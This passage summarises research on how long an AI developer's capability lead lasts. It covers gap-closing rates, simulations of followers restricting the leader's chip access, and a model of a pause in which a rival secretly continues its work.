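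Recent leads look more like the cases in which the gap closes. Zhang and colleagues studied 47 cases in which a developer's release improved its position relative to the five leading developers. The average advantage fell from 0.51 standard deviations of capability to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after 12. They estimate the rate of decline at 0.5 to 0.7 a year, faster than any Sytsma considered. The comparison is rough because Sytsma's rate concerns productivity in rival economies and theirs concerns benchmark scores. Most of their data also come from before AI did much to speed up research.

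The rate could change if AI takes over more of that research. In Sytsma's simulations, this also made the leader harder to stop. The follower could respond once the leader's income was five times its own, for example by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips. Among cases that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap, the strongest response prevented it in 93% without self-reinforcing AI and in about 12% with it.

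Gan's model suggests that even a long lead may not be decisive. In one scenario, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly continues. The follower overtakes after a year and stays ahead for the rest of the pause. But it no longer has anyone to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability level. The original leader therefore still wins the race to AI that surpasses human scientists, less than four months after resuming work. Gan doesn't estimate how long a lead must be to be decisive, but tries values from zero to 18 months.
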